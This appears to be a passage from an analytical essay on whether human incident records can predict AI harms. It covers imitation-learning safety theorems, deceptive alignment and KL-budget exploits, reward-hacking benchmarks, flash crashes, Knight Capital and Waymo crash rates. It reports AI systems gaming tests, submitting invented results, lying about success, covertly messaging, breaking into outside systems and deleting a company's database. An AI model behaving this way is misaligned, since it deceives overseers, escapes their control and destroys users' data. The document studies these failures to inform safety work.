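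The researchers then asked 21 people with AI experience to assess a product of their choice. Each participant drew a diagram of how they would judge its risks, examined the suggested incidents and revised the diagram. Participants wanted to know how a failure had happened, who had suffered, which country's laws applied and what safeguards the new product already had. One said that a privacy incident would not really apply to a company that had already obtained informed consent.

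Tang and colleagues added 13 features based on these comments and retrained the system. Type of technology, which had the most weight among the original features, fell to third, behind the setting in which the product runs and its field of use. GPT-4o preferred the new suggestions to the simpler method's in 224 of 245 comparisons (91%), but it used new criteria, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

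The participants were asking much the same question as the one in the constraint test, but the study doesn't show that their answers were right. It had no control group, and nobody checked whether the suggested incidents later happened to the products. GPT-4o also supplied the relevance scores used to train the system, so its grades partly measure agreement with its own earlier judgments, though it agreed with a human judge on 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons. Tang and colleagues add that noting that a safeguard exists does not fully show whether it would interrupt a particular failure.

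### When "AI is different" is a good answer

People who worry about AI often answer a reassuring precedent by saying that AI is different. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, argues that this answer carries most of the weight in arguments for catastrophe and gives three examples:

- People have controlled coerced populations for millennia. The reply is that a superintelligent system would be more capable and more alien than enslaved people were.
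- Humans and chimpanzees do not strictly optimize for anything. The reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find measures to optimize and workarounds that nobody can foresee.
- AI systems do not yet rapidly improve themselves, because progress depends on building hardware and on research that needs computing power. The reply is that a more capable system would get around those limits.

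In each case, someone rejects the precedent by assuming a system so powerful that the comparison no longer holds. AgentMa calls this premise "self-sealing" because superintelligence lies outside every sample, enough intelligence is supposed to remove any bottleneck, and the imagined system is so vague that it can differ in whatever way the argument requires. No evidence from existing systems could refute the premise. AgentMa thinks this explains why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

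AgentMa adds that philosophical arguments of this kind have been bad at predicting the world. Scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so deductions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. AgentMa quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who debated their theories intensely but missed ideas that now seem far more relevant to economic development, such as voluntary exchange and entrepreneurship.

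One reader, Vivek S, replied that the history of electricity and television is weak evidence about whether AI will automate all mental work, because the mechanism by which AI could do so is much clearer. He saw no good alternative to conceptual reasoning for judging whether humans will lose control. In a comment on *But AI is Different*, an AI agent called Luci argued that the essay's point applies in both directions, since if nobody can predict an unprecedented system, nobody can be confident that AI is relevantly the same as past cases either. Luci concluded that wide uncertainty calls for caution when the stakes are so uneven.

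AgentMa's criticism applies to the claim that a clever enough system would find a way around anything, but not to every claim that a case is different. The collider's critics named a specific difference, the speed of the collision products, which affected whether the Earth's survival was evidence of safety. This difference also led to a prediction that astronomers could check, because dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars.

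A claimed difference between people and AI should count only if someone names it, shows that it affects the constraint that kept the human incident rate low, and derives an observable prediction from it. "AI agents do not fear prison" qualifies because it implies that threats of punishment will not change their behavior. "AI runs on silicon" is a difference, but it isn't tied to any constraint. "A superintelligence would outwit any auditor" concerns a constraint, but it yields no observable prediction until someone specifies how the system would do so or what weaker systems should already be able to do.

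A claim that fails this test may still be true. That possibility counts toward Ord and colleagues' P(not *A*), the chance that the reassuring argument is flawed. It is a good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion, but not to raise an estimate of 5% to 50%.

Skeptics who say that a constraint will carry over have to meet the same standard. Someone who expects conscience to restrain AI systems should predict that models will refuse to cheat when they have the chance. In Ozer and Nti's main experiment, the two Claude models refused, but the other three models did not.

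## Checking for optimization pressure: when human behavior bounds an AI's and when it stops doing so

An AI system might acquire human restraint by copying what people do, even if punishment wouldn't deter it and it needs no helpers. If developers train a system only to act as people would, it should hardly ever do things that people never do. The argument from the human record is strongest for such a system. But developers usually then train the system to score well on some measure, and this optimization pressure can make behavior that is extremely rare among people common in the system.

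### A good imitator of people

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider systems that learn to predict what a person would do next and then do it. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An AI system that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. They conclude that an advanced imitator would very likely not do this, because it should imitate humans well.

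Cohen and Hutter describe a training process that corrects the AI system whenever it departs from what a person did. This gives them a reason to expect the system to resemble people, which a skeptic who cites loyal employees lacks. They ask critics to justify every step of any account in which this process fails, and they respond to six such accounts.

One objection, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that an imitator might model the people it observes as acting optimally. Predictors favor simple explanations, and "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would". The imitator would then pursue goals optimally itself, which could mean taking control of anything that might get in the way. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all its data, and even the most painstaking human work, such as making ever smaller computer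 chips, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure a goal is achieved. A system clever enough to take over should be able to tell the difference.

Another objection adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. It supposes that an agent with its own goals forms inside the network during training. The agent imitates people faithfully so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goals once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter answer that such an agent would form only if it helped to predict people, so it would need no beliefs about a world that continues after the prediction. They add that it could not protect itself from training. Another part of the network would have to do the predicting, and the agent would only approve the result. Approving the result doesn't require an agent, so training should replace it with something simpler.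 Cohen and Hutter admit that this last point is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how developers design the network.

When Grilo (2024) shared an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, on an online forum, Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has taken total control because nobody has been able to. By the constraint test, the empty record would then be weak evidence about an imitator with greater abilities. Grilo replied that very few people want that much power. Barnett disagreed, saying he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. He still thinks imitation learning is probably safe, but only because he doubts that it would produce godlike abilities.

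Barnett's objection is stronger against the premise about control than against the one about extinction. He is "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people would not want to cause extinction, though he adds that nobody has any direct evidence of what people would do with total power. Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that some people want humanity to die out, so it matters whom the system imitates.

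### A theorem about unlikely events

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a result that supports the case for imitation. The imitator starts with a large set of possible models of the demonstrator, the person it copies. At each step, it keeps the models that best fit the demonstrator's past choices. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

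According to the theorem, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The imitator also asks for help less and less often. In one simulation, it took over restaurant recommendations for a travel agency whose three clients would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

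The guarantee depends on the true demonstrator being among the models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. It is also loose, because if the probability that a human causes an event falls from one in a billion to one in a billion billion, the theorem's upper limit for the imitator falls only about eightfold. The theorem is therefore informative only about events that people would practically never cause.

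### How much a small departure allows

Developers of language models usually start with a system that predicts human text. They then apply reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earn a high score, or reward. To keep the new system from straying too far, they often limit how much its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action, can depart from the original one, the base policy. A common measure of this departure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

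KL(*π* ‖ *β*) = Σ *π*(*x*) × ln(*π*(*x*) / *β*(*x*))

Here *π*(*x*) and *β*(*x*) are the probabilities of behavior *x* under the new policy and the base policy, and Σ sums over all possible behaviors. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if the new policy ever does something that the base policy never does. It measures how much evidence an observer of the new policy would gather, on average, that it is not the base policy.

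Suppose the base policy has a chance *b* of performing some act during its lifetime, and training raises this to *q* while changing everything else as little as possible. The divergence is then:

*q* × ln(*q* / *b*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *b*))

If *b* is one in a billion, a lifetime budget of 1 nat still allows about a 6% chance of the act, and a budget of about 9.7 nats allows a 50% chance. The table gives the same calculation for more common acts.

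| Chance under the base policy | Highest chance with 1 nat | Budget that allows 50% | Budget that allows certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 2.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 6% | 9.7 nats | 20.7 nats |

When the base rate falls a millionfold, from the first row to the last, the highest probability that 1 nat allows falls only from 22% to 6%. So even if researchers show that people almost never do something, and that the base policy copies people perfectly, this doesn't show that the trained system will almost never do it.

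The budget allows these increases but does not cause them. Training makes an act more common only if the act, or something closely linked to it, tends to earn reward. Secretly ruining a project would usually lower an agent's score, while hiding a failed test could raise it. So before relying on a human rate, researchers should ask whether the harmful act would help the system score well.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

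In practice, the base policy only approximates the trusted humans it copies. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* ("RL" is reinforcement learning), show why this makes a KL limit less reliable. Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct route between two places is never longer than a detour through a third. So even if the new policy is close to the base policy, and the base policy is close to the humans, the new policy may not be close to the humans.

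A coin example shows how the bound can fail. Suppose a trusted coin never lands heads. After watching many tosses, a careful imitator still cannot rule out heads, so it gives heads a 1 in 200 chance. The trusted coin's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.005 nats, and a new coin that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But the new coin sometimes lands heads, which the trusted coin never does, so its divergence from the trusted coin is infinite.

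The paper's main theorem concerns how a system trained for reward could exploit this leftover doubt. The theorem assumes an ideal predictor that covers every computable explanation of human behavior, each written as a program, and halves an explanation's starting weight for each extra bit of code.

Any explanation of how people behave can be altered by adding an instruction to stop acting like a person and maximize reward if a certain event ever happens. No amount of human behavior from before the event can distinguish the two versions, because both fit it equally well. The altered version is less plausible only because its program is longer, so the predictor must leave some probability that people will turn into reward maximizers when the event occurs. A system trained for reward can therefore behave normally until the event and maximize reward afterwards, with only a limited KL divergence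 from the predictor.

Up to a constant that depends on the units, the theorem's limit on that cost is:

*d* + *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v* × *ξ*)

*K* is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The four terms are:

- *d* is a small, fixed amount of code for searching through plans, updating probabilities and switching behavior. It does not depend on the event or on how long the system runs.
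- *K*(*U*) is the length of the program that defines the goal. "Add up the rewards" is very short.
- *K*(*E*) is the length of the program that recognizes the unprecedented event, so simple events cost least.
- *K*(*v* × *ξ*) is the length of the program that computes the reward the system aims for, *v*, multiplied by the probability the predictor gave to the history so far, *ξ*. This term is the hardest to interpret, but a small adjustment to *v* can make the product simpler.

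Suppose these add up to 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text. The switch would then add about 693 nats to the total divergence. Over a million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), that averages less than 0.001 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

A weaker version of Krueger's point about simplicity applies here. If the imitator assigns some probability to people acting optimally, even a low one, training for reward can push it toward acting optimally itself.

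More human data helps very slowly, because none of the four terms directly depends on the amount of data. A longer history only uses up some of the simple unprecedented events. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in your life last month with the simplest in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit, even the logarithm of a logarithm. Developers of driverless cars have a similar problem, since their cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

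Under the rule of three, ten times as much exposure in the human data lowers the upper limit tenfold but barely raises the safe KL budget.

### The teacher that said nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this theory with the language model Mixtral. Mixtral played a student, and the agent they trained played the teacher. An automatic rater scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the teacher could depart from Mixtral's own predictions by a total of no more than 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

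The teacher learned to say nothing. The student tended to do the same, which the rater scored as neutral, or 0.5, and empty messages left room for many more of these rewards. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used much of its budget early to establish the silence and needed little more to maintain it. GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

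A budget of 10 nats can make a behavior certain if its original probability was 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations used for training includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the imitator already overestimated how often humans do this, and later training made it normal.

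Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and it confirms only part of the theory. In the theorem, the dangerous behavior is simple because "maximize reward" is a short instruction, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. They also discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others, so the experiment shows what happens when optimization succeeds, but not how often it succeeds.

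The theorem assumes an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and it proves that a suitable policy exists but not that training would find it. The result is cause for concern only if earning nearly the maximum reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for very capable systems that could seize control of their own reward.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from the 2022 theorem as the base policy. As long as its set of models includes the true one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and anything the demonstrator would never do stays impossible. They sum this up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the system would sometimes have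 to stop and ask for help.

Even a perfect version would protect much better against acts people never do than against acts they do very rarely, and an empty record is consistent with both.

### Goodhart's law

The silent teacher illustrates Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimizes for it. AI researchers call the resulting behavior reward hacking. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines it as any behavior that raises the measured reward while lowering the true reward, the one developers would be happy to optimize.

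*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL limit can also fail when errors in the measure are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose one answer in a billion is wrongly given a million points. Raising the frequency of that answer to one in 1,000 adds only about 0.013 nats of KL divergence per answer but raises the average score by about 1,000 points, even though 999 answers in 1,000 are no better than before. Capping the reward prevents this.

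This kind of optimization can also make hacks less frequent but more severe, so the number of incidents can fall while the problem gets worse.

### How often models game their measures

People game measures too, as when teachers drill pupils for a test at the expense of the subject. Anyone who knew this history would have correctly predicted that AI systems trained on measures would game them, but the history is much less helpful for predicting how often.

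*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in tests METR published in 2025, models reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 70% when the prompt included "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when it told them to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models computing tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. The British government's AI safety institute (AISI) tested five models on hacking exercises with strict rules, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figure for one of the five. The table lists these 2026 results with three that Rogero cites, from METR, the software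 company Cursor and the research group Transluce. It also includes another METR figure from *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a campaign newsletter by Secure AI Now.

| Test | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman: 13 models on multi-step computing tasks | Any of six kinds of exploit | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| Thaman: the same models on harder versions | The same | 1.2% to 22.3% |
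| METR: Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of a programming test | Attempted reward hacking | About 80% of attempts |
| METR: AI agents on its hardest tasks | Cheating | 16% of successful runs |
| Cursor: Claude Opus 4.8 Max on software repairs | Retrieving a known solution | 63% of successful runs |
| AISI: GPT-5.4 on hacking exercises | Attempts to go outside the rules | 14.1% |
| Transluce: real coding sessions | Severe cases of lying about success or weakening oversight | Nearly 2% |

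These rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers counted different things and some counted only successful runs. The researchers also reported no rates for people doing the same tasks, so the results don't show that models cheat more than people would. But the rates vary so much that no single human rate could match them all.

Training seems to explain much of the variation. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share a design and the same initial training data. The model that learned mainly from examples in its later training exploited shortcuts 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for the one that learned by reinforcement learning. Other parts of the later training also differed, so the comparison is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

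However, strong optimization does not always lead to frequent hacking. Two Claude models had a hacking rate of zero on the standard tasks. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability in its own tests. It thinks the details of training matter more, including training meant to make models behave well. Rogero reports that other studies have had conflicting results on whether more capable models hack more often.

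Task difficulty also affects how often models use exploits. All 13 models Thaman tested had higher exploit rates on the harder versions, though the increase for either of the two Claude models alone could be due to chance. The harder versions offered the same exploits, but honest work took about twice as many steps. A low exploit rate on easy tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on hard ones.

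Incidents within a run are not independent either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that played ten games of Wordle in a row with access to a file containing the solution. They often found the exploit only after several games, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Nine honest games are therefore weak evidence about the tenth, and someone applying the rule of three should count whole runs instead of games.

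Cheating can also distort estimates of what a model can do. METR tried to measure the length of the software tasks, in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. Its estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It found the overt cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI's ability to catch it suggested that the company would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

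### Familiar and unfamiliar tricks

Many hacks look like ordinary human misconduct. In one of Thaman's tasks, a DeepSeek model had to train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its work and inferred that the script never opened the program. It then submitted invented accuracy figures and an empty file, much as a person might falsify paperwork.

Other AI behaviors are harder to find in the human record. A teacher whose pay depended on students' moods might flatter them or hand out easy grades, but would be unlikely to fall silent. AISI once gave a model a task that was impossible because of a setup mistake, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

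The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were apparently also trying to cheat on tests. According to Rogero, OpenAI models had exploited an internal software system to exchange messages for more than two months beforehand, and they later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws in early July and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Students often cheat on exams, but they rarely attack another organization's computers to get the answers.

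Lists of human tricks are still useful for closing obvious loopholes. Thaman reduced the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with precautions such as protecting the scoring files and checking each step, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. An experienced auditor might have suggested most of these precautions. But Thaman expects them to work less well as models find subtler exploits, including ones that no person has tried.

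## Checking for speed: harm done before anyone can step in

An AI system that makes the same mistakes as people, no more often, can still do far more harm if it works faster. Most human incidents stayed small because a colleague, a customer or an alarm interrupted them. Incident records therefore reflect both the errors and the interventions, and rarely separate the two.

A simple model separates them:

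harm = rate of harmful actions × time until someone stops them

If a clerk makes one bad payment a minute and a supervisor steps in after ten minutes, the result is 10 bad payments. Software that makes a thousand a second would make 600,000 in that time. To keep the total at 10, someone would have to stop the software within a hundredth of a second. These figures hold only if the rate is steady and the harm can keep growing, which is not always realistic, since some harms, such as deleting a database, can happen only once.

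Speed can also change how many incidents enter the record. Suppose clerks make 1,000 serious mistakes a year, and colleagues catch 990 of them before any money leaves the bank, so the record contains ten incidents. An AI system with the same error rate, whose payments go out before anyone can check them, would cause 1,000 incidents. A forecast based on the human record would be too low by a factor of 100.

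### Crashes shorter than a human reaction

Stock markets are a good place to study speed because computers now do most of the trading, which people used to do. *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release, describes a study in which the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues examined the prices of many stocks, to the millisecond, from January 2006 to February 2011. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) gives their definition of an extreme event. In a crash, the price had to fall at least ten times in a row, by at least 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. A spike was a rise that met the same thresholds. The researchers found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day.

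People need about a second to react to danger, and even a chess grandmaster takes around 0.65 seconds to realize he is in trouble. Trading chips can act in a fraction of a millisecond. Johnson's team found that price crashes and spikes became much more common as their duration fell below human reaction times, and concluded that ultrafast computer trading produced them. Johnson argues that very fast algorithms have to be simple, so they have few strategies available and tend to make the same trades at the same time.

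Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) dispute this explanation in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. They found 5,529 mini flash crashes in large US stocks in 2007 and 2008. In almost 60% of them, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%, and in more than 40%, a single order moved it enough to meet the 0.8% threshold for a mini flash crash. A person could have placed such an order, whereas only algorithms can place a burst of small orders within milliseconds. In 2008, Goldman Sachs stock had 124 crashes and Apple stock had nine. The researchers attribute the difference to gaps in the list of waiting orders for Goldman Sachs, which let a large order push the price further.

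Their data recorded times only to the second, but members of the same research group later used finer data. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, which suggests that a shortage of waiting orders matters more than who is trading. Of the 2021 events, 444 occurred in American Airlines stock on one day in January, when investors who had bet against certain stocks were rushing to buy them back.

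The critics have good reason to doubt that algorithms caused most of these events. But a crash that ends in 1.5 seconds is over before anyone can react, no matter who placed the order that started it. Most of the events were small. The average price change in the 2007–2008 data was about 1.5%, and a quarter of the events had almost completely reversed after one more trade. So an event isn't necessarily serious just because nobody could intervene.

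### The Flash Crash of May 2010

A much larger crash lasted long enough for people to watch it. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the level of the S&P 500 stock index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the account that two US regulators published that September. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

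High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. But they soon began selling too, and the E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. Volume per minute over the whole episode was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The program tied its sales to volume, so it sold faster as trading grew heavier. By 2:45:28 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the orders waiting to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

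The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, testified that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

A record of human traders' errors would have contained many large, badly timed sales, and an analyst using it would have correctly predicted that another one could push prices down. The analyst would probably have missed how fast the fall spread to other securities. The record would also have included many sellers who held back when they saw the price dropping, which this program could not do. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders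 could.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, staff moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed a new function that was turned on by the same switch as the old one. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.

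When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the eighth server ran the old function without its counter, so it kept sending new orders for customer orders that had already been filled. Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other stocks it did not own. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

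Senior staff saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened, so Knight's main problem was the time it took to stop the router. The monitoring screen did not show account limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the positions were building up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began to make the same error.

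Someone with a record of human mistakes could have predicted nearly every step of this, since people forget to copy files and make bad decisions in a hurry. They could not have predicted the size of the loss, because a trader who lost count while filling 212 orders by hand could not have made 4 million trades before someone noticed. The SEC said that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

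Knight's own record of automated errors would not have shown how large the loss could be either. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Anyone who treated that as the worst case would have underestimated the later loss by a factor of about 60. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing only that specific problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

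### An AI agent and a nine-second deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent took 9 seconds to delete the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single command to the cloud provider, Railway, removed both the data and the backups stored with it. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

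According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's software accepted the command without requiring confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data. The agent's access also extended well beyond the test environment it was supposed to work in.

A record of engineers' errors would be useful here, because an engineer with the same access could have sent the same command and deleted the database just as quickly. The record might miss the pause beforehand, when a person might have looked up what the command did or asked a colleague. Nobody knows how often such pauses prevent a deletion, since an engineer who reconsiders leaves no incident to record. A single case also can't show whether AI agents delete databases more often than engineers do.

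The rate in the speed model matters little for this kind of harm, because one action did all the damage. Even a supervisor who watched the agent constantly would have been too late. The useful safeguards were a confirmation step before the deletion and a backup the agent could not reach.

### When speed makes little difference

Some harms depend on physical steps that a fast agent cannot shorten. Suppose a saboteur needs a day to alter the drawings for a bridge, and builders then need six months to build it. An AI system that works a thousand times faster could alter the drawings in under 90 seconds, but construction would still take six months, so inspectors would have almost as long to find the flaw as they would with a human saboteur. The human record of how often inspectors catch such flaws would remain relevant, unless the AI system also hid them better.

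A slow step helps only if someone uses the time to intervene. Knight's systems began sending automatic e-mails about the faulty function at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. Staff received 97 of these e-mails but did not act on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

Automatic pauses can also make an agent's speed less important. At 2:45:28 p.m. during the Flash Crash, the Chicago exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds to prevent a further cascade of falling prices. When trading resumed, prices stabilized and soon began to recover. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using such pauses more, followed by an orderly reopening, to give other traders time to place orders.

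However, a brake has to respond to the right signal. The Dow's total fall of 9.16% was too small to trigger a market-wide trading halt. Knight's limit on order prices did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 that started the trouble. A rule that compared the number of shares leaving the router with the number customers had ordered would have been more useful. An AI agent must also lack permission to switch off its own brake.

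### Comparing time to harm with time to stop

To check for speed, researchers need to estimate the time to harm and the time to stop for both the AI system and the people in the record. The time to harm runs from the first harmful action until the damage is both unacceptable and hard to undo. The time to stop includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and cutting off the agent's access.

Suppose clerks at a shop sometimes issue wrong $50 refunds at a rate of ten an hour, and a supervisor checks the refunds at the end of each eight-hour day. The worst day in the record would cost $4,000. An AI agent that made the same error ten times a second would cost $14.4 million before the supervisor's check. If the shop can't afford to lose more than $4,000, its time to harm would shrink from eight hours to eight seconds. Many copies of the agent making the error together would shorten it further.

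The shop could still use the human record to estimate how often the error begins, if the agent is as error-prone as the clerks. But it would have to calculate the size of the loss from how fast the agent works and how long someone takes to stop it. The shop could also make the old figures relevant again by blocking refunds automatically after the eightieth, or by holding all payments until the supervisor has checked them.

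When people have to stop the harm, running a drill gives a better estimate of how long they will take than guessing does. Knight's staff noticed the problem almost at once but took longer to stop it, so a loss estimate based only on the time to notice would have been much too low.

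## Checking for scale: driverless cars and failures shared by a whole fleet

A company can install the same driving software in thousands of cars. Even if the software makes no more mistakes per mile than a person, and makes them no faster, many copies may make the same mistake at the same moment. Driving is a good way to study this because governments have counted human crashes for decades and now count driverless ones too. The human record has been an excellent guide to how often one driverless car crashes, but almost useless for predicting when a hundred of them will stop in the road together.

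### How to build a human benchmark

A human benchmark is a rate of human incidents matched to the conditions in which an AI system operates. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes a comparison of its cars with a human benchmark and explains how it calculates the benchmark.

The human crash rate is the number of vehicles in police crash reports divided by official estimates of miles driven. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles in the areas it serves, and it leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. It compares outcomes that have roughly the same definition in both sets of records, such as crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. Minor scrapes would be a poor basis for comparison because Waymo has had to report scrapes that most drivers would never report to the police.

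The human benchmark is about 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and about 2 in Phoenix. Because location affects the rate this much, Waymo weights the human rate for each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Pearl and Bareinboim describe the same reweighting, using age groups instead of neighborhoods.

Drivers also fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. If the police have records of 680 such crashes, the true number is probably about 1,000, so the benchmark has to rise by nearly half.

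A comparison of crash rates can also mislead if it counts crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless cars. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A driverless car that collides with somebody else's car once every 100 miles is exactly as crash-prone as they are, but it will look twice as dangerous if its rate is compared with the human figure of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

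### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied this method to 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. The cars had significantly lower crash rates than human drivers at every severity tested. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes with other vehicles were 96% less common. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

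By June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million miles. The table gives Waymo's figures for that whole period.

| Outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |

The correction for unreported crashes affects only the second row. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on the correction. The first row is based on only about three serious crashes, since Waymo reports 55 fewer than the 58 the benchmark predicts for human drivers. Three crashes could easily occur by chance if the true average were as low as one or as high as eight, so the real reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

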